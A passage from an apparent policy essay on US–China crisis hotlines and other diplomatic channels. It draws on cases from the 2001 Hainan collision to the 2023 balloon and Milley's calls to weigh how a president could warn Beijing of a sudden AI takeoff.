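A Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan on April 1, 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base without permission. Elmgren and Koh report that American calls on the leaders' line again went unanswered. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, negotiated with the foreign ministry instead, and it took eleven days to resolve the standoff. On April 11 he delivered a letter that said "very sorry" twice, once for the pilot's death and once for the landing, and China let the crew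 go.

#### Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022

Biden and Xi spoke for more than two hours on July 28, 2022, and Xi warned Biden about Taiwan. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, landed there five days later. The leaders had communicated clearly, but Biden did not control Pelosi, and the Chinese government did not accept that as an excuse.

Chinese forces then fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, and senior Chinese officers did not return the Pentagon's calls. China also cancelled several series of military talks, including the maritime talks. It never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link, but Elmgren and Koh describe the link as dormant and effectively unusable.

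#### The balloon, 2023

An American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina on February 4, 2023. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his counterpart the same day, and Beijing refused. The Chinese defense ministry later said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Other officials got through within a few months. Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan met China's top diplomat Wang Yi in Vienna that May, and CIA director William Burns secretly visited Beijing. But Austin did not speak to China's new defense minister until April 2024. It was the first substantive conversation at that level in 17 months, according to *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024).

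The improvement was brief. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on human control of nuclear decisions, but three days later, on November 19, Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that the Chinese minister had turned down a meeting with Austin.

The defense channels therefore have the worst record, while diplomats and intelligence chiefs have had some success. A week's delay like Jiang's would use up about 6 percent of a four-month takeoff, and a silence as long as the one between the defense chiefs would outlast the takeoff by more than a year. But these cases can't establish how often hotlines fail. Ruhl points out that governments keep most crisis communications classified, so quiet successes may be missing from the record.

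### Why Beijing does not answer

Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. To many American officials, not answering looks like recklessness or bad faith. There are at least three explanations for China's behavior, and each has different implications for an AI takeoff.

A Chinese officer who answers a crisis call has little authority to say anything until the top leaders settle on a position. That can take days, because they want an account from their own side before they listen to the other. After the 2001 collision, that account came from the military, which blamed the American pilot. If news of an AI takeoff came as a surprise, Xi would probably want a briefing from Chinese scientists before he responded. Washington should therefore not treat silence on the first day as a sign of hostility.

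Silence can also be a deliberate way to show displeasure. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Liu compares what the two governments meant by "strategic stability" after the May 2026 summit. In Washington, the phrase often means reducing risk between rivals. Liu reads the Chinese statements as also requiring respect for China's "core interests", above all Taiwan, which the White House's fact sheet did not mention. A government with that view has little reason to keep talking as usual to a government that has just crossed one of its lines, because taking the call would suggest that the offense was minor.

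The objection Americans find hardest to accept is that hotlines encourage dangerous conduct, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. In this view, a hotline makes it less risky for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, so they do it more often. Li Shangfu, then China's defense minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign militaries to stay away.

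American officials reply that the two militaries will meet at sea whether or not either side wants them to, and that a hotline matters most when relations are worst. This argument is weaker for AI, because Beijing could reasonably say that a hotline makes it safer for American companies to run experiments they shouldn't run at all. A president who paused the experiments before calling would have a much better answer to that objection than one who only wanted to keep Beijing informed.

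Chinese opinion varies. Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has praised the 1972 agreement by which the American and Soviet navies avoided incidents at sea. The military commentator Song Zhongping told Global Times that better hotlines would help keep the peace. At the summit with Trump and Putin, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms that would reduce misjudgments. But such mechanisms are easy to praise during a friendly year, and no crisis has tested them since.

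### General Milley's calls

In October 2020, American intelligence indicated that Chinese commanders feared an attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on October 30. Ruhl writes that the call reportedly went over the Defense Telephone Link and that Milley allegedly said, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Milley called Li again on January 8, 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the Capitol, and assured him that the American government was stable.

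Both calls got through, and no attack or panic followed. The calls may not have been the reason, since China might have done nothing anyway. Across all the cases, Beijing ignored calls when it was angry and wanted to show it, and took them when it was afraid and wanted information. News of an American takeoff would resemble 2020 more than 2022, unless the president called in the same week as a large arms sale to Taiwan.

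When the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa described the calls in a book in September 2021, Trump said that Milley had committed treason if the account was true, and Senator Marco Rubio urged Biden to dismiss him. Critics objected most to Milley's apparent promise to warn an adversary of an American attack. Milley told the Senate that he had coordinated the calls with the defense secretary's office, and that eight other officials had listened to the first call and eleven to the second. He also said that he had been conveying the president's policy, because he was certain Trump did not intend to attack.

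Trump did not forgive Milley for the calls, and wrote in 2023 that in earlier times the punishment would have been death. Biden pardoned Milley in advance on his last day in office, and the new administration withdrew Milley's security detail within days. Any American officer would remember this before reassuring Beijing about an AI system on his own initiative. The episode would also make Chinese officials question whether a general who did call had the president's support.

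Contacts between generals are also fragile on the Chinese side. Li Shangfu disappeared from public view less than three months after his speech in Singapore, and the Communist Party later expelled both him and his predecessor.

### The rocket that Russia had been warned about

On January 25, 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks before. The notice got lost somewhere in the Russian bureaucracy, and the crew of an early-warning radar near Murmansk didn't know about the launch.

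The radar picked up a large, fast object that could have been a missile from an American submarine. Its purpose could have been to set off a single nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's defenses before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase that linked him to the nuclear forces. Within minutes the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, toward the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard.

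Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything, partly because relations were good and a lone missile made little sense as an attack. But communication still failed, because the accurate notice Norway had sent the Russian government well in advance had not reached the people watching the screen.

Something similar could easily happen after a takeoff message. Suppose Trump tells Xi on Monday that an American company will spend the week moving its models to more secure sites and resetting equipment all over the world. Xi discusses this with a few advisers and keeps it secret, so the news doesn't reach the press. On Wednesday, a Chinese military cyber unit notices American engineers disabling servers in several countries at once. Because of the secrecy, the unit hasn't heard the news either, so it reports a possible attack.

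Once the message has arrived, the sender can reduce this risk by asking which commands the recipient has told. A notice to duty officers could give the times, places and kinds of activity to expect, as a notice to pilots does, without mentioning the AI breakthrough. The American side also needs to inform its own commands, because its cyber command might otherwise react to Chinese precautions that Xi has already told the president about.

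### Comparing the channels

No existing channel is fast, secret, authoritative and technically competent at once. The ratings below are rough judgments. "Secrecy" refers to whether outsiders would notice the two sides were in contact, and "leak risk" refers to the chance that someone reveals what they said.

| Channel | Speed | Secrecy | Technical understanding | Authority | Leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
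| Leaders' call | Hours to days | Low, since both sides usually announce calls | Low | Highest | Medium |
| Defense Telephone Link | Two days or more | Medium | Low on AI | High for military matters only | Medium |
| Ambassador with a letter | Hours | High | Low | High if the president signed it | Low |
| Special envoy | One or two days | High if the trip stays hidden | High if an expert goes along | High | Low |
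| Bessent and He Lifeng | Hours | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| AI incident channel | Unknown until both sides staff it | Medium | Potentially high | Low | Medium |
| Maritime talks | Months | Low | None on AI | Low | Medium |
| Unofficial experts | Hours to weeks | Medium | High | None | High |

Interpreters, note-takers and advisers listen to leaders' calls, and some of them may later talk. In 2017 The Washington Post published transcripts of Trump's calls with the leaders of Mexico and Australia. In 2019 an official's complaint about Trump's call with the president of Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. If a call about a takeoff leaked early, the message would become public.

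A letter delivered by the ambassador is less likely to leak and lets the president word the message exactly. Precise wording matters because "SI" and "intelligence explosion" have confusing translations, and an interpreter working live may pick the wrong one. But a Chinese vice minister who receives the letter may hesitate to pass such strange news to superiors, or may soften it.

Bessent can reach He Lifeng quickly, and their talking would surprise nobody, but Beijing might mistake the message for a bargaining move. An envoy looks like a better option than the table may suggest. Burns's 2023 trip shows that Beijing will receive a senior American in secret even while refusing to talk to the Pentagon. An envoy can also bring a scientist to answer questions on the spot.

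Beijing would face a different mix of problems if it made the call. Someone in Washington would almost certainly pick up, but the message might leak. In March 2025, Trump's national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to a group chat where officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen. A Chinese leader who remembered this would probably insist on speaking to very few people, which would raise the risk that American duty officers never heard about the call.

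### Who could lawfully send it

The US president can speak to foreign governments and decide which secrets to share with them. In May 2017 Trump told the Russian foreign minister about intelligence that an ally had supplied in confidence. Many officials were appalled, but few lawyers thought he had broken the law. A takeoff would involve a company's trade secrets as well as government secrets. Federal employees can go to prison for revealing trade secrets without authority, so anyone below the president would want a written order specifying what to disclose.

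Congress has added obstacles for particular agencies. Since 2011 it has restricted dealings with China by NASA and the White House science office. The Justice Department argued that year that such a restriction was unconstitutional where it interfered with the president's diplomacy. A 1999 law limits what the Pentagon may show Chinese officers during military exchanges. Neither restriction would stop a president determined to warn Beijing, but lawyers could lose a day arguing over who may join the follow-up call, a question they could settle now.

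A company executive or researcher has no such authority. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids unauthorized Americans to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. Prosecutors have brought only two indictments under it and never won a conviction. Export controls and the espionage laws would be a more serious threat, especially once the government had classified the work. A researcher who feared that Washington was hiding something dangerous would face less legal risk by going to an inspector general or a congressional committee.

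In China, the question is more political than legal. Xi leads the Party, the state and the armed forces, and hardly anyone would dare reveal a Chinese takeoff to Washington without his approval. A scientist who did so could face prosecution under the state secrets law. Even an official who only wanted to report an accident might wait for permission, which is another reason to agree beforehand on what duty officers may say.

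### A leader's call, followed by experts

These constraints favor starting with the two leaders and bringing in experts almost at once. Only Xi can order the Chinese armed forces not to act, and only Trump can assure him that the United States is not preparing to attack. Experts are needed because neither man can explain how a company measured its research speed or what a runaway model could do.

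The request for the call needs as much care as the call itself, because Chinese aides will ask what it is about before they agree to a time. They could mistake "an urgent AI matter" for another complaint about theft. American officials might instead say that the president wants to speak within 24 hours about the security of both countries, that the matter concerns neither trade nor Taiwan, and that no attack is under way. If Beijing refused the call, the officials would have revealed nothing about a takeoff.

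The call should be short. Trump could give the main facts in a few sentences, tell Xi that China's foreign ministry already had a written text in English and Chinese, and name the American who would answer questions. Each side would then appoint two or three people with technical knowledge to talk the same day. A separate notice would go to the military duty officers. An envoy could discuss anything too sensitive for the phone later that week.

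Some officials would rather start at a lower level, with scientists or with Bessent, and involve the presidents only once both sides understood the facts. That would be calmer and would avoid the risk that Trump improvises or boasts. It is probably the better order for an ordinary accident. In a takeoff, however, each extra layer would add days and give the news another chance to leak, and Xi might hear it from his spies before Trump told him.

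Sending the message by several routes helps only up to a point. Suppose, for illustration, that each route has a 60 percent chance of reaching Xi within a day if Beijing is willing to listen. With three independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 94 percent. But if there is also a 30 percent chance that Beijing has told everyone not to respond to Americans, the overall chance falls to 66 percent, and a fourth route raises it only to 68 percent. Choosing a week without a dispute over Taiwan could help more than adding another route.

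Beijing can read a letter even if it refuses to reply, which is an advantage over any kind of call. If Xi's office had not agreed to a call within a day, the ambassador could still deliver the full text, with a telephone number and the name of the person waiting to answer.
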